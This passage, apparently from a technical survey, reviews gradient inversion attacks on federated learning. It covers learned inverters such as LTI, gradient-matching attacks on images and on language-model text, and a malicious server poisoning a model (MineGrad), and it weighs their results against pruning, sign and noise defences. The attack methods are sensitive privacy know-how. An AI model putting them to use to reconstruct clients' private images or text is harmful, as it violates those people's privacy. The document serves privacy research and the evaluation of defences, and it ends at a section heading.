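The inverter takes the whole gradient as its input, so it has to be very large. ResNet20's gradient has 270,000 entries, so a first hidden layer of 3,000 units would need 270,000 × 3,000 = 810 million weights. Wu and colleagues reduce this number by feature hashing, which randomly assigns each gradient entry to one of a smaller number of bins and adds up the entries in each bin. For example, suppose the gradient is (0.4, −0.7, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5). If the first and fourth entries share a bin, the second and fifth share another, and the third has its own, the inverter receives (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). The assignment is the same for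 every gradient, so the inverter can learn what each bin's total tends to indicate about the image, but it can't separate the entries that were added together. Hashing halves the length of ResNet20's gradient. LeNet's gradient has only 15,000 entries, which is small enough to use without hashing.

The network has three fully connected layers, with 3,000 or 10,000 hidden units depending on the available memory, and outputs 3,072 pixel values for each image in the batch. It learns what photographs look like from the auxiliary data, without an explicit rule such as a penalty on rough images. Training takes 200 passes through those data and about an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card (an RTX 2080). All clients in a round start from the same parameters, so a single inverter can attack them all. In a later test by Chen and Liu (*Gradient Inversion Transcript*, 2025), a trained LTI model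 took 0.003 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while the search of Geiping and colleagues took about half an hour.

### Why squared error produces blurred images

Several images may be compatible with the same defended gradient, and an inverter trained with squared error does not pick one of them. For any inverter h and a single private image x, the expected error splits into two parts:

E‖h(g) − x‖² = E‖h(g) − E[x|g]‖² + E‖x − E[x|g]‖²

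Here E[x|g] is the average of all images that could have produced g, weighted by their probability. The second part of the expected squared error does not depend on the inverter, so training can reduce only the first part, which is zero when the inverter returns that average. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 given the gradient. Returning 0.5 always gives a squared error of 0.09. Returning either 0.2 or 0.8 gives an error of zero half the time and 0.36 the other half, which averages 0.18. The inverter therefore learns to return grey. Across a whole picture, this averaging preserves large areas of colour, where the compatible images agree, but blurs edges and textures, where they differ.

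In the Bayesian framework of Balunović and colleagues, the best attacker returns the most probable image when success means getting very close to the original. LTI is instead trained for low average error, so its reconstructions may not look like real photographs.

If a gradient carries no information about the image, the inverter can only return the prior-only guess, whose error on CIFAR-10 is the pixel variance of about 0.063. A well-trained inverter should never do much worse, whereas a failed search can have an error several times as large. An MSE of 0.014, for example, is 22% of 0.063, so the inverter has recovered 78% of the variance in pixel values. Some of that variance is easy to recover, because an attacker who learned only each image's average colour would have an MSE of about 0.04 and recover roughly 36%.

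Detail in LTI's reconstructions is easier to attribute to the gradient than detail from a generator-based attack. GGL, an attack by Li and colleagues, searches a generator's inputs. When Guo and colleagues gave it random noise in place of the client's gradient, it still produced realistic pictures of the right kind of object, as long as it had the correct label. Training an inverter with squared error, by contrast, discourages convincing detail that the gradient does not support, because wrong detail raises the error.

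### CIFAR-10 results against two search attacks

Wu and colleagues used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as auxiliary data and attacked 1,000 images from the test set. They compared LTI with Geiping and colleagues' attack and a stronger one, GI-GIP, after adjusting both to the defences.

*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* introduces GI-GIP, which starts, like GGL, by searching for the generator input whose picture best matches the gradient. Some generators take only 100 numbers as input, so this search is much smaller than one over pixels and soon finds a plausible picture. It then stalls because no generator can produce every possible photograph. GI-GIP therefore fixes that input and adjusts the generator's weights, separately for each private image, until the gradients match more closely. On undefended gradients from batches of four ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 ×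 64 pixels, searching over pixels gave a PSNR of 13.8 dB. Searching only the generator's inputs gave 14.3 dB, adjusting only its weights gave 14.7 dB, and doing both in sequence gave 15.6 dB. GI-GIP is the fairer comparison for LTI because both attacks learn about images from other data.

The defences were sending only the signs of the gradient entries, pruning 99% of the entries, and adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The paper describes pruning inconsistently, first as removing a share 1 − α of the entries and then as keeping that share. With α = 0.99, the second description must be the intended one, because removing the smallest 1% of the entries would hardly affect an attack. The table gives mean squared errors, which should be compared with the error of 0.063 for a guess based on the prior alone.

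| Network, batch size | Attack | No defence | Signs | 99% pruning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 1 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.150 |
| LeNet, 1 | GI-GIP | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| LeNet, 1 | LTI | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| LeNet, 4 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.105 | 0.265 | 0.169 | 0.206 |
| LeNet, 4 | GI-GIP | 0.009 | 0.082 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
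| LeNet, 4 | LTI | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| ResNet20, 1 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.133 |
| ResNet20, 1 | GI-GIP | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| ResNet20, 1 | LTI | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| ResNet20, 4 | Geiping and colleagues | 0.125 | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.123 |
| ResNet20, 4 | GI-GIP | 0.086 | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.229 |
| ResNet20, 4 | LTI | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.039 |

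For a single image and LeNet, LTI recovered a large share of the pixel variance: 94% without a defence, 78% from signs, 54% from the pruned gradient and 81% from the noisy one. In the published examples, the pictures LTI recovered from signs show recognisable objects, while the attack of Geiping and colleagues failed on every example and GI-GIP succeeded on one of four. Without a defence, GI-GIP was more accurate than LTI on LeNet and produced much sharper pictures.

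LTI's margins over the other attacks are large partly because those attacks do so badly. With a defence in place, 23 of the 24 scores for the two search attacks are worse than the prior-only guess, a flat picture with an error of 0.063. The exception is GI-GIP on a single pruned LeNet gradient. For signs and a single LeNet image, LTI beats the attack of Geiping and colleagues by 0.102, but that attack is itself 0.053 worse than the flat picture. For ResNet20 and a batch of four, the corresponding figures are 0.237 and 0.209, so nearly nine tenths of LTI's lead comes from the older attack doing worse than the flat picture. Comparing LTI directly with the flat picture avoids this problem, and LTI's reported error is below 0.063 in all 16 tests.

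A search attack beat the flat picture in only one defended test, on the pruned LeNet gradient, and LTI's advantage there was modest. LTI had lower pixel error than GI-GIP, but the two were nearly equal on LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to a viewer. Wu and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.472 for LTI and 0.474 for GI-GIP.

On ResNet20, LTI had a lower error with signs (0.013) than with the full gradient (0.018). Anyone with the full gradient can compute the signs, so the signs cannot contain more information. The inverter must therefore have missed information in the full gradient, probably because gradient entries differ greatly in size between layers and between images. Signs put them all on the same scale, which makes the network easier to train. LTI's error is thus only an upper limit on the error of the best possible attacker. It proves a leak when it is low, but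 it may be high only because the inverter was too weak.

ResNet20 with a batch of four looks like such a case. The MSE stays between 0.035 and 0.039 with or without a defence, about the same as for an attacker who knows only each image's average colour. If the defences were limiting the attack, removing them should have lowered the error. The reported errors may also be too low. Wu and colleagues give mean PSNRs of 12.3 to 12.6 dB for the same four tests, but a mean PSNR cannot be lower than the PSNR of the mean MSE, and MSEs of 0.035 to 0.039 correspond to 14.1 to 14.6 dB. One set of figures must be wrong. If the MSEs are wrong, the true values were at least 0.055 to 0.059, and LTI recovered almost nothing from these batches.

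The results for single images are better supported, and they contradict the earlier belief that sharing only gradient signs, pruning gradients heavily or adding noise of 0.1 reliably prevents reconstruction. They do not test differential privacy at a useful strength, since this noise would give an ε of 284 even with clipping at 1.

### How much auxiliary data the attack needs

With LeNet and single images, Wu and colleagues trained LTI on 500 to 50,000 auxiliary images. Its error fell steadily with more images, but 5,000 worked nearly as well as the full set. With 500, LTI still had a lower error than both search attacks under every defence. Under pruning, its error was therefore below GI-GIP's 0.043, and so below that of the prior-only guess. Under sign compression and noise, beating the search attacks is a weak result, since a flat picture would also have beaten them.

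Chen and Liu found a stronger dependence on the amount of auxiliary data when they repeated the test without a defence. LTI's MSE fell from 0.039 with 1,000 images to 0.033 with 2,000, 0.027 with 5,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. They used a different version of LeNet, which may explain part of the difference. In their setting, an attacker with 1,000 images recovered little more than average colours.

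The auxiliary images also have to resemble the private ones in some respects. To test this, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two sets of five classes. They drew the private images from the first set and the auxiliary images from both, in varying proportions. When 1% of the auxiliary images (250) came from the private classes, LTI still had a lower error than the better search attack, and its error on gradients reduced to their signs was at most 0.02. When none of the auxiliary images came from those classes, the error became very high.

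The 250 pictures seem more likely to help by giving the network examples of gradients for the five new labels than by teaching it what the new kinds of object look like, which would probably take more pictures. When an inverter is trained only on the second half of the classes, none of its training gradients have the negative error signal, which marks the correct class, in one of the first five positions. A neural network can behave erratically on kinds of input that were absent from its training data.

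An attacker with no images from the private classes can make up for much of that lack by generating artificial ones. Wu and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, ranging from broad changes in brightness to fine texture.

1. Transform the auxiliary images into wave strengths.
2. Compute the mean and variance of these strengths across the images.
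3. Draw new strengths from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance.
4. Transform the result back into pixels, and add the new images to the training set.

The artificial images show no objects, but they are smooth like photographs, because in both, broad waves are strong and fine ones are weak. Drawing pixel values from a Gaussian distribution instead worked much worse, with an error of 0.045 on undefended gradients, compared with 0.015 for the wave method.

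| Auxiliary data | No defence | Signs | 99% pruning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, 50,000 images | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Other classes, plus artificial images | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| Prior-only guess | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

The mismatched data roughly doubled the errors when the attacker had only the gradient's signs or a noisy gradient, but every score was better than the prior-only guess. The attacker recovered 43% of the pixel variance from signs, 29% from the pruned gradient and 54% from the noisy one. This version was slightly worse than GI-GIP under pruning, with an error of 0.045 compared with 0.043, contrary to the claim in the paper's caption that it beats GI-GIP under every defence. For images this small, at least, realistic smoothness in the training images seems to matter more than showing the right objects. However, the auxiliary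 images all came from CIFAR-10, so they had the same size, framing and processing as the private images.

Chen and Liu tested milder mismatches between the attacker's and client's data, without defences. When the attacker and client shared six of their eight CIFAR-10 classes, LTI's error rose from 0.015 to 0.029. Their version of GI-GIP had an error of 0.065, no better than a flat picture. In a test on facial-expression images, an inverter trained on a large general collection had an error of 0.020 on other faces from that collection and 0.033 on faces from a small specialised one.

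Guo and colleagues regard the need for similar auxiliary data as the main weakness of trained inverters, since a server may not know what its clients' data look like. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* suggests training a generator on the gradients that clients send over many rounds, without any example images, and then using it to attack those clients. It reports reconstructions as good as those from a generator trained in advance. LTI cannot learn this way because its training requires pairs of gradients and known images.

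### Model size, batch size and changing weights

The inverter has to grow with the model it attacks. Without hashing, an inverter whose first layer has 3,000 hidden units would need 330 billion weights in that layer to attack a language model with 110 million parameters. Hashing solves the memory problem, but greater compression merges more gradient entries. Wu and colleagues suggest that a method based on the model's structure might compress the gradient more effectively.

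Learning to Invert (LTI) attacks batches of at most four images and predicts that larger batches would make learning harder. Guo and colleagues independently tested LTI on undefended gradients and found that it did worse with larger batches, higher resolution and more complicated networks. They trained it for 5,000 passes, compared with 200 in the original work, and still judged its reconstructions unsatisfactory. They used only 64 images per dataset, but the trend agrees with the theory that with a larger batch or photograph, more images are compatible with the same gradient, so their average is blurrier.

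Gradient matching works much worse on a well-trained model, where different images produce similar gradients, but training the model made little difference to LTI. A likely explanation is that the attacker trains a new inverter for each state of the model, which can learn to magnify small differences that would barely affect a general measure of distance.

That adaptation also makes the inverter specific to one set of model weights. The same image produces a different gradient after the server updates the model, so an inverter trained for one round gradually loses accuracy in later rounds. Chen and Liu measured this effect by training the inverter on gradients from one client's model and testing it on gradients from another client's model, which had trained separately. The table gives LTI's MSE on undefended CIFAR-10 gradients.

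| Images used for the separate training | No separate training | After 10 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.032 | 0.036 |

An old inverter is therefore still useful after small changes, but after 20 passes through 10,000 images it has lost about 44% of its advantage over the flat picture. The server can restore the accuracy by retraining the inverter, which takes an hour or more for each round it attacks. If the server stores the clients' updates and the parameters it sent them, it can choose a round and build the inverter months later.

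### Inverters built around the attacked model

LTI feeds the whole gradient into a general-purpose network. Later attacks also use what the attacker knows about how the model computes its gradient. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* describes one such attack, GIT, which works backwards through the attacked model. A layer's weight gradient is its error signal times its input, so an attacker who has an estimate of the layer's output and the gradients on both sides can estimate the input. That input is the previous layer's output, so the attack can repeat the step until it reaches the image. In the version used for most experiments, a small network learns each backward step from examples. For models with shortcut connections, such as ResNets, these small networks follow the same shortcuts.

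The attacker in this work does not know the model's weights, but it can insert its own images into one client's data and read the resulting gradients. An honest-but-curious server already has the weights and can compute as many image-gradient pairs as it likes, so it could use GIT more easily.

With 10,000 training pairs and no defence, GIT had an MSE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10 with LeNet, and LTI had 0.015. With a ResNet, their errors were closer, at 0.032 and 0.035. GIT's reconstructions of ImageNet photographs bore little visual resemblance to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.84 to 0.85. Chen and Liu found that images with large areas of uniform colour came out best. Both results would be expected if GIT outputs an average of the many images compatible with a gradient.

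Pruning hurt both inverters only when it was extreme.

| Share of the gradient pruned | LTI | GIT |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 99% | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| 99.9% | 0.049 | 0.040 |

These results, from a different group, confirm the central finding about LTI. They also suggest that protection begins at around 99.9% pruning, where the inverters recovered roughly as much as the average colour of each image. Chen and Liu conclude that trained inverters rely mainly on the largest gradient entries, which pruning keeps.

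In the newer tests, noise with σ = 0.1 left both errors unchanged, at 0.015 for LTI and 0.010 for GIT. In the original tests, the same noise tripled LTI's error from 0.004 to 0.012. These findings are compatible because the inverter trained on only 10,000 pairs already made larger errors than those the noise caused in the better-trained one. The noise may therefore still have removed information in the newer tests.

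A trained inverter's output can also be the starting point for a search, which can restore the missing detail. On undefended ResNet gradients from CIFAR-10, GIT followed by the search of Geiping and colleagues reached an MSE of 0.002, compared with 0.032 for GIT alone and 0.080 for the search alone. The search failed when it started from a random image, but GIT gave it a blurred version of the right picture to refine. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where the error fell from 0.039 to 0.021. These tests did not include a defence, and whether the combination works as well on defended gradients depends on the search having a suitable objective.

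*Fast Generation-Based Gradient Leakage Attacks against Highly Compressed Gradients* avoids the large input layer by inverting features instead of gradients. The attacker first trains a generator, again with squared error, to turn the features that enter the model's final layer back into auxiliary images. The attacker then recovers a client's features by dividing the final layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients. In a batch, each label's gradient row mixes the features of the image with that label and small contributions from the other images. The attack estimates these contributions from the rows of classes absent from the batch and subtracts them before dividing. Reconstruction takes a few milliseconds. The method needs the labels, and two images with the same label blend into one. Unlike LTI, it does not train on compressed gradients, but it can tolerate pruning because the surviving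 entries keep their exact values.

The more heavily gradients are compressed, the more an attack must rely on its prior. *Using Highly Compressed Gradients in Federated Learning for Data Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) reports success when only 0.1% of the gradient remains. The attack starts its search from a generated image instead of random noise and compresses the candidate's gradient in the same way as the client's. Partway through, it cleans up the image with a trained denoising network, then resumes the search. The paper describes this as a 700-fold improvement over attacks limited to "70% compression", which makes sense only if those attacks needed 70% of the gradient to remain. The final search helps correct false details that the denoiser added, though 0.1% of the gradient can rule out only some of them.

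### Recent attacks and a defence tested without them

A malicious server can improve a trained inverter by also changing the model. In *The Gradient Puppeteer* (2025), the attacker trains a decoder to reconstruct images from a fixed selection of gradient entries and chooses the model's parameters so that those entries retain as much of the image as possible. This makes the gradient more informative than the honest model's gradient, which LTI uses, so the results don't show what an honest-but-curious server could recover.

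Other recent work uses auxiliary data to attack models that clients only partly retrain. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks vision transformers, a type of image model, fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation. In this method, clients train small added matrices and leave the original weights unchanged, so the server receives far fewer gradient entries. The attack searches the inputs of a generator trained on public images, which makes it more similar to GGL and GI-GIP than to LTI. Guo and colleagues also attacked such models, by adjusting a generator's weights. They recovered small images fairly well but failed on high-resolution photographs, and smaller pretrained models leaked less.

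Defence designers do not always test against a trained inverter. In November 2026, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* proposed adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, which keeps the angle between the true and defended gradients fixed and so harms training less. The attacks it lists include several searches and generator-based methods, but not LTI. An attacker could apply this defence to auxiliary gradients as easily as any other.

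The paper's definition of safety has the same gap. It measures how far the private image lies from any image whose ordinary gradient equals the defended one. That distance matters to an attacker who treats the defended gradient as the true one, but LTI learns to undo the defense's change. If a client doubled its gradient, the paper's theorem would count this as protection, because its safety bound grows with the distance between the defended and true gradients. The server could still recover the true gradient by dividing by two.

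## Recovering text from defended language-model gradients

When several images could have produced the same gradient, an inverter trained on images can return a blurred average of them. Text can't be averaged this way, because a language model reads it as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often 30,000 to 50,000 words and word pieces. An attack that misses the right token returns a different one. *TAG* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds that a name or a date is of little use to an attacker unless it is exactly right.

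But a short text also contains little information. Sixteen tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 hold at most about 250 bits, a hundredth of the raw size of a CIFAR-10 image. After 99% pruning, a model with 1.1 million trainable parameters still sends 11,000 gradient entries, which can hold far more information than a short text. The text's safety therefore depends on what those entries contain and whether an attacker can decode them.

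### Where a language model leaks its text

The server can recover words most easily from the gradient of the embedding layer, a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up only the vectors for the tokens in the text. The gradient for a token's row is the sum of the error signals at every position where the token occurs, so it is exactly zero for a token that does not occur. For the sentence "the dog bit the man", only four rows are non-zero, and the server can identify the four words from them. These rows alone don't show who bit whom, because "the man bit the dog" uses the same ones.

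Clients can close this leak by freezing the embedding layer, which keeps its values fixed, and sending no gradient for it. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) describes freezing as a low-overhead defence that does not make the model less useful. It also notes that, for a single text, the gradient of a trainable position table can reveal word order.

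Models that learn to predict the next token have a second leak. In these models, the text is its own label, since the right answer at each position is simply the next token. If the output layer scores each token v with a vector u_v, the error signal passed back from a position is

Σ p_v · u_v − u_next

where p_v is the predicted probability of token v. In an untrained model the first term is nearly the same everywhere, so the error signals differ mainly by the vectors of the private tokens themselves. Freezing the embedding layer does not remove this signal. A text classifier leaks much less this way, because it has only one label for a whole sentence.

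### TAG, the baseline attack

TAG is a gradient matching attack. Like Zhu and colleagues' attack on sentences, it searches for token vectors and labels and then takes the nearest tokens. Deng and colleagues found that most gradient entries in language models are close to zero while a few are large, and the large ones dominate a squared distance. A mismatch of 0.1 counts 10,000 times as much as one of 0.001 when squared, but only 100 times as much in absolute value. TAG therefore adds the absolute differences to the distance for each layer:

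‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖₂ + α·‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖₁

The weight α is larger for the early layers, which are closest to the text.

Against undefended models of the BERT family, TAG recovered 29% of the tokens from the smallest model and 50% from the largest. It was much worse at recovering word order, with a ROUGE-2 of 3% to 15%. When Deng and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary from 21,128 to 30,522 tokens, token recovery fell from 55% to 34%. *Decepticons* (2022) attributes the drop to the larger number of possible labels. That makes sense for next-token prediction, but this test used CoLA, where each sentence is labeled either acceptable or unacceptable, so the larger choice of words seems a likelier cause.

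### Learning to Invert on two language tasks

Wu and colleagues compared LTI with TAG on two models. One was a BERT classifier with 86 million trainable parameters that classified CoLA sentences. The other was a three-layer transformer with 1.1 million trainable parameters that predicted the next token in 16-token passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They froze the embedding layer in both models, partly because this is common in fine-tuning and partly because the layer's gradient would reveal the tokens directly, leaving an attacker little need for inversion. Each gradient came from a single text.

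LTI trained its inverter the same way as for images, with 8,551 CoLA sentences or about 180,000 WikiText passages as auxiliary data. For each position in the text, the inverter outputs a probability for every token, and the attack picks the most probable one. The noise had σ = 0.001 for CoLA and 0.01 for WikiText, and carried no privacy guarantee. The table gives token accuracy. The "frequencies" columns are for a version of LTI whose only auxiliary data is how common each word is.

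| Defence | CoLA, TAG | CoLA, LTI | CoLA, frequencies | WikiText, TAG | WikiText, LTI | WikiText, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 61.9% | 52.0% | 74.1% | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Signs | 1.6% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 88.1% |
| 99% pruning | 5.7% | 58.9% | 38.7% | 34.3% | 70.8% | 86.2% |
| Noise | 5.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% | 64.3% | 82.5% | 90.3% |

On CoLA, the defences lowered LTI's accuracy by at most eight percentage points. TAG's very low accuracy there understates how much it recovered. Without a defence, its ROUGE-1 was 51%, against 65% for LTI, so it found many of the right words but put them in the wrong places.

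One private sentence was "the weights made the rope stretch over the pulley". Across the four settings, LTI's reconstructions ranged from an exact copy to "the weights leaked the the the over the pull below", with "the weights kept the rope stretched broke the pulley" in between. TAG's included "made the rope 179 richard pull". Wu and colleagues observe that LTI's mistakes are mostly common words such as "the". An inverter that picks the most probable token will default to common words wherever the gradient carries little information about the token.

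### Padding and the prior-only guess

The CoLA scores need a correction because not every token they count is private. BERT adds a start marker and an end marker to each sentence and pads short ones. Wu and colleagues print three CoLA sentences of 16 tokens each, and 11 of those 48 tokens are markers or padding.

They do not mention leaving these tokens out of the accuracy, and the scores suggest they counted them. On undefended CoLA gradients, the frequency-only version reaches 52% accuracy but only 46% ROUGE-1. If both measures covered the same units, ROUGE-1 could not be lower, since any word in the right position is also a shared word. This evidence is not conclusive, because a smaller gap also appears on WikiText, where the passages have no padding. That gap may come from scoring whole words in one measure and word pieces in the other.

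An attacker who ignored the gradient and always guessed the start marker, twelve copies of "the" and three padding tokens would get 13 of the 48 positions in the three printed sentences right. That is 27%, over three times TAG's best accuracy on CoLA. Three sentences are too few for a reliable baseline, but part of LTI's lead over TAG clearly comes from knowing the format. If a quarter of all positions hold markers or padding and LTI always gets them right, its accuracy on the actual words is about 49% without a defence, 52% with sign compression, 45% with pruning and 39% with noise. These figures are still far higher than guessing common words would achieve.

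The WikiText scores need no such correction, because the passages are unbroken text and always guessing the most common token would get only a few per cent of tokens right.

### Why the next-token model leaks more

Wu and colleagues suspect that LTI does better on WikiText because the labels there are the text itself. Their printed examples support this. All 12 of LTI's WikiText reconstructions get the first token wrong, even when everything after it is right. For example, a passage that begins "12 NCAA Division I men's basketball season" comes back as "of NCAA Division I men's basketball season". Nothing in the passage precedes the first token, so it probably never served as a label. An attack that always misses one token in 16 cannot score above 93.8%, and LTI's best result is 91.1%.

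TAG's perfect score on sign-compressed WikiText gradients looks like an error, and Wu and colleagues say they checked it for that reason. They had given TAG the same wrong-sign objective as the image searches, and they concluded that it happens to guide the search better than the objective for full gradients. Anyone with the full gradient can compute its signs, so the wrong-sign objective should also work on an undefended gradient. TAG's score of only 74% on undefended gradients therefore reflects a poor search. The wrong-sign objective did much worse on CoLA, where TAG recovered 1.6% from signs.

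It also exposes a weakness in LTI. The WikiText signs evidently identified every token, yet LTI missed 29% of them.

### An inverter trained on random words

The frequency-only version of LTI trains on text made by drawing each word at random according to how common it is, regardless of its neighbours. The attacker needs a list of word frequencies but no sentences resembling the client's.

On CoLA, the version trained on random text did worse than the one trained on real sentences, as one would expect. Under pruning and noise, its ROUGE-1 fell below TAG's, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. On WikiText, it beat the version trained on real text in every test, by 15 to 17 points when gradients were pruned or reduced to their signs. Wu and colleagues leave the reason to later work. One likely explanation is that the inverter can't predict a random word from its neighbours, as it could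 in real text, so it must learn to recover each word from the gradient. The attacker can also generate as much random text as needed, which makes the inverter less likely to memorise a limited set of passages. Neither advantage helps much if the gradient contains little information about each word, which may be why real sentences worked better for CoLA.

The attack on the next-token model therefore depends very little on auxiliary data. An inverter trained without grammatical sentences cannot produce one by guessing, so almost everything it recovered correctly must have come from the client's gradient.

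### Grab under pruning and noise

Grab, the attack by Feng and colleagues, uses no auxiliary text. It searches for token vectors using much the same distance measure as TAG, but adds two steps.

Dropout, a common training method, switches off random units at each step. The attacker does not know which units the client switched off, so Grab searches for them along with the text. Grab also searches for a better word order. It goes through the sentence position by position, tries each recovered token there, and keeps the four arrangements whose gradients best match the client's. It then repeats the search for token vectors, starting from the improved order.

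The tests used BERT and CoLA, with embeddings frozen and dropout active. The ROUGE scores exclude markers and padding. Feng and colleagues measured the defenses' effect on model performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing. The undefended model scored 0.77. When the client pruned its gradient, Grab set the same entries of its own candidate gradients to zero. The last column shows the results without this masking.

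| Share pruned | Model's MCC | Grab, ROUGE-1 | Grab without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 87.7% | not applicable |
| 75% | 0.72 | 89.2% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.67 | 89.4% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.61 | 87.6% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.45 | 85.9% | 0.7% |

Pruning 99% of the gradient cut the model's MCC by two fifths and Grab's ROUGE-1 by about two points. Knowing one extra detail of the defence, the mask showing which gradient entries were pruned, makes the difference between recovering nearly all of the text and recovering none.

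It also explains an apparent contradiction between the two groups' results. Wu and colleagues report that TAG keeps a ROUGE-1 of 43% on CoLA after 99% pruning, while Feng and colleagues report 0%. Wu's group had adapted TAG to compare only the gradient entries that survive pruning, and Feng's group ran it unchanged. All the scores below are for BERT on CoLA at 99% pruning.

| Attack | Text or statistics from outside | Adapted to pruning | ROUGE-1 |
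|---|---|---|---|
| TAG, run by Feng and colleagues | none | no | 0.0% |
| Grab without the mask | none | no | 0.7% |
| LTI, frequencies | word frequencies | yes | 35.7% |
| TAG, run by Wu and colleagues | none | yes | 43.3% |
| LTI | 8,551 sentences | yes | 60.1% |
| Grab | none | yes | 85.9% |

These numbers can't safely rank Grab above LTI, because the experiments differed in other ways too. Grab was tested with dropout active, which Wu and colleagues do not mention, but it was given the labels and sentence lengths in the main comparisons. The two groups also used different sentences and scoring methods. Still, with or without outside data, every adapted attack recovered a good deal of text, while the unadapted attacks recovered almost none.

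Feng and colleagues clipped the gradient before adding noise, as in DP-SGD. Grab rescaled its candidate gradients to the length of the client's and recovered substantial amounts of text at almost every noise level they tried. Feng and colleagues conclude that noise cannot stop the attack, even when it destroys most of the model's usefulness, but their privacy accounting does not support so broad a claim. The weakest noise lowered the MCC to 0.74 with an ε of 11 billion, and the strongest lowered it to 0.25 with an ε of 2.4 million. The experiment shows that this model tolerated noise badly, but none of the noise levels was high enough for differential privacy to give a meaningful guarantee.

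### Noise on a larger language model

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) attacks a more modern model, the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, without matching the whole gradient. For certain weights in an attention layer, the gradient is the result of multiplying each token's internal vector by its error signal and adding up the products. Every column of that gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the private token vectors. If the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has entries, the columns span only a small part of the space, and the vectors of wrong tokens nearly always lie outside it.

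An earlier attack, DAGER, tests whether each token in the vocabulary lies in that space. Noise tilts the space slightly, so even the right tokens fail the test. TIGER instead adjusts a candidate vector until it lies as close to the space as possible in 15 layers at once, then picks the nearest token. It works from left to right because in this kind of model each token's vector depends only on the tokens before it. TIGER uses public text only to choose starting points, and film reviews worked as well as Wikipedia.

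With 16-token passages, the ROUGE-1 scores were as follows.

| Noise, σ | DAGER, one passage | TIGER, one passage | TIGER, batch of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 98.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 97.4% | 83.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 94.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 71.1% | 19.4% |

DAGER's failure at a noise level of 0.00001 is another case where a defence looks strong because the attack is brittle. Noise this small did the client no harm, since the model's accuracy hardly changed until σ passed 0.01.

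The last figure in the table, TIGER's 19.4%, may be no better than guessing. Kalikman and colleagues also ran LAMP, a search that uses a language model to favour fluent text, on batches of eight from a different Gemma model. It scored 18.5% without noise and 19.1% with it. Since noise did not lower LAMP's score, that score probably comes from common words, and TIGER's similar score may too. So noise of 0.001 left a single passage badly exposed but seems to have protected a batch of eight from TIGER. The paper describes these settings as defended by differential privacy, but it mentions no clipping, and noise alone gives no formal privacy guarantee.

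### MineGrad and a poisoned model

With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), clients send gradients only for small added matrices, so an honest-but-curious server receives much less information. DAGER, for example, can handle no more tokens than the rank of those matrices, typically between 1 and 64. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) overcomes this limit with a malicious server that gives clients a poisoned pretrained model. The attack needs no auxiliary data because the server builds the leak into the model by hand.

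1. The server gives each position in the text its own pair of very large values, +100 and −100, in the vector that marks the position.
2. It sets the frozen layers so that the token vectors pass through them unchanged.
3. It sets the LoRA matrices so that each column of the gradient responds to one position's large values. That column is then almost a multiple of the token vector at that position.
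4. When the client's gradient arrives, the server divides each column by the known multiple, subtracts the position vector, and looks up the nearest word.

A rank-4 matrix reveals four tokens, so four layers are enough to recover a 16-token text. Recovery was perfect or nearly perfect on most of the models and datasets tested.

Pruning 99% of the gradient made no difference to the attack. Sami and colleagues explain that the poisoned model makes most other gradient entries zero, so pruning mainly removes zeros. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 also failed to stop the attack. Their formula shows that this noise is weak relative to the gradient. With the published settings, each column is about three times the token vector, which puts the planted values near 300. Sixteen such columns have a combined length of more than 1,600.

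Clipping the gradient to 1 stopped the attack. If the client clips by length, the signal shrinks more than 1,600-fold, while any noise added afterwards stays the same size. Noise of 1 would then hide the text and give an ε of about 10 for one release. But clipping by length without noise should not stop a server that expects it. The server planted the values of 100, so it could rescale the gradient until they reappear and then read the text as before. The attack probably failed because its decoder divides by a fixed number.

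## What differential privacy proves about reconstruction

Every attack described so far that succeeded despite added noise did so when the noise was so weak that differential privacy (DP) guarantees almost nothing. At useful strengths, evidence of protection has to come from proofs, which also cover attacks not yet invented. DP itself only limits how well an attacker can tell two datasets apart, so a limit on reconstruction requires further theorems. Some bound the attacker's chance of a close reconstruction, and others bound the average error.

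### Reconstruction robustness

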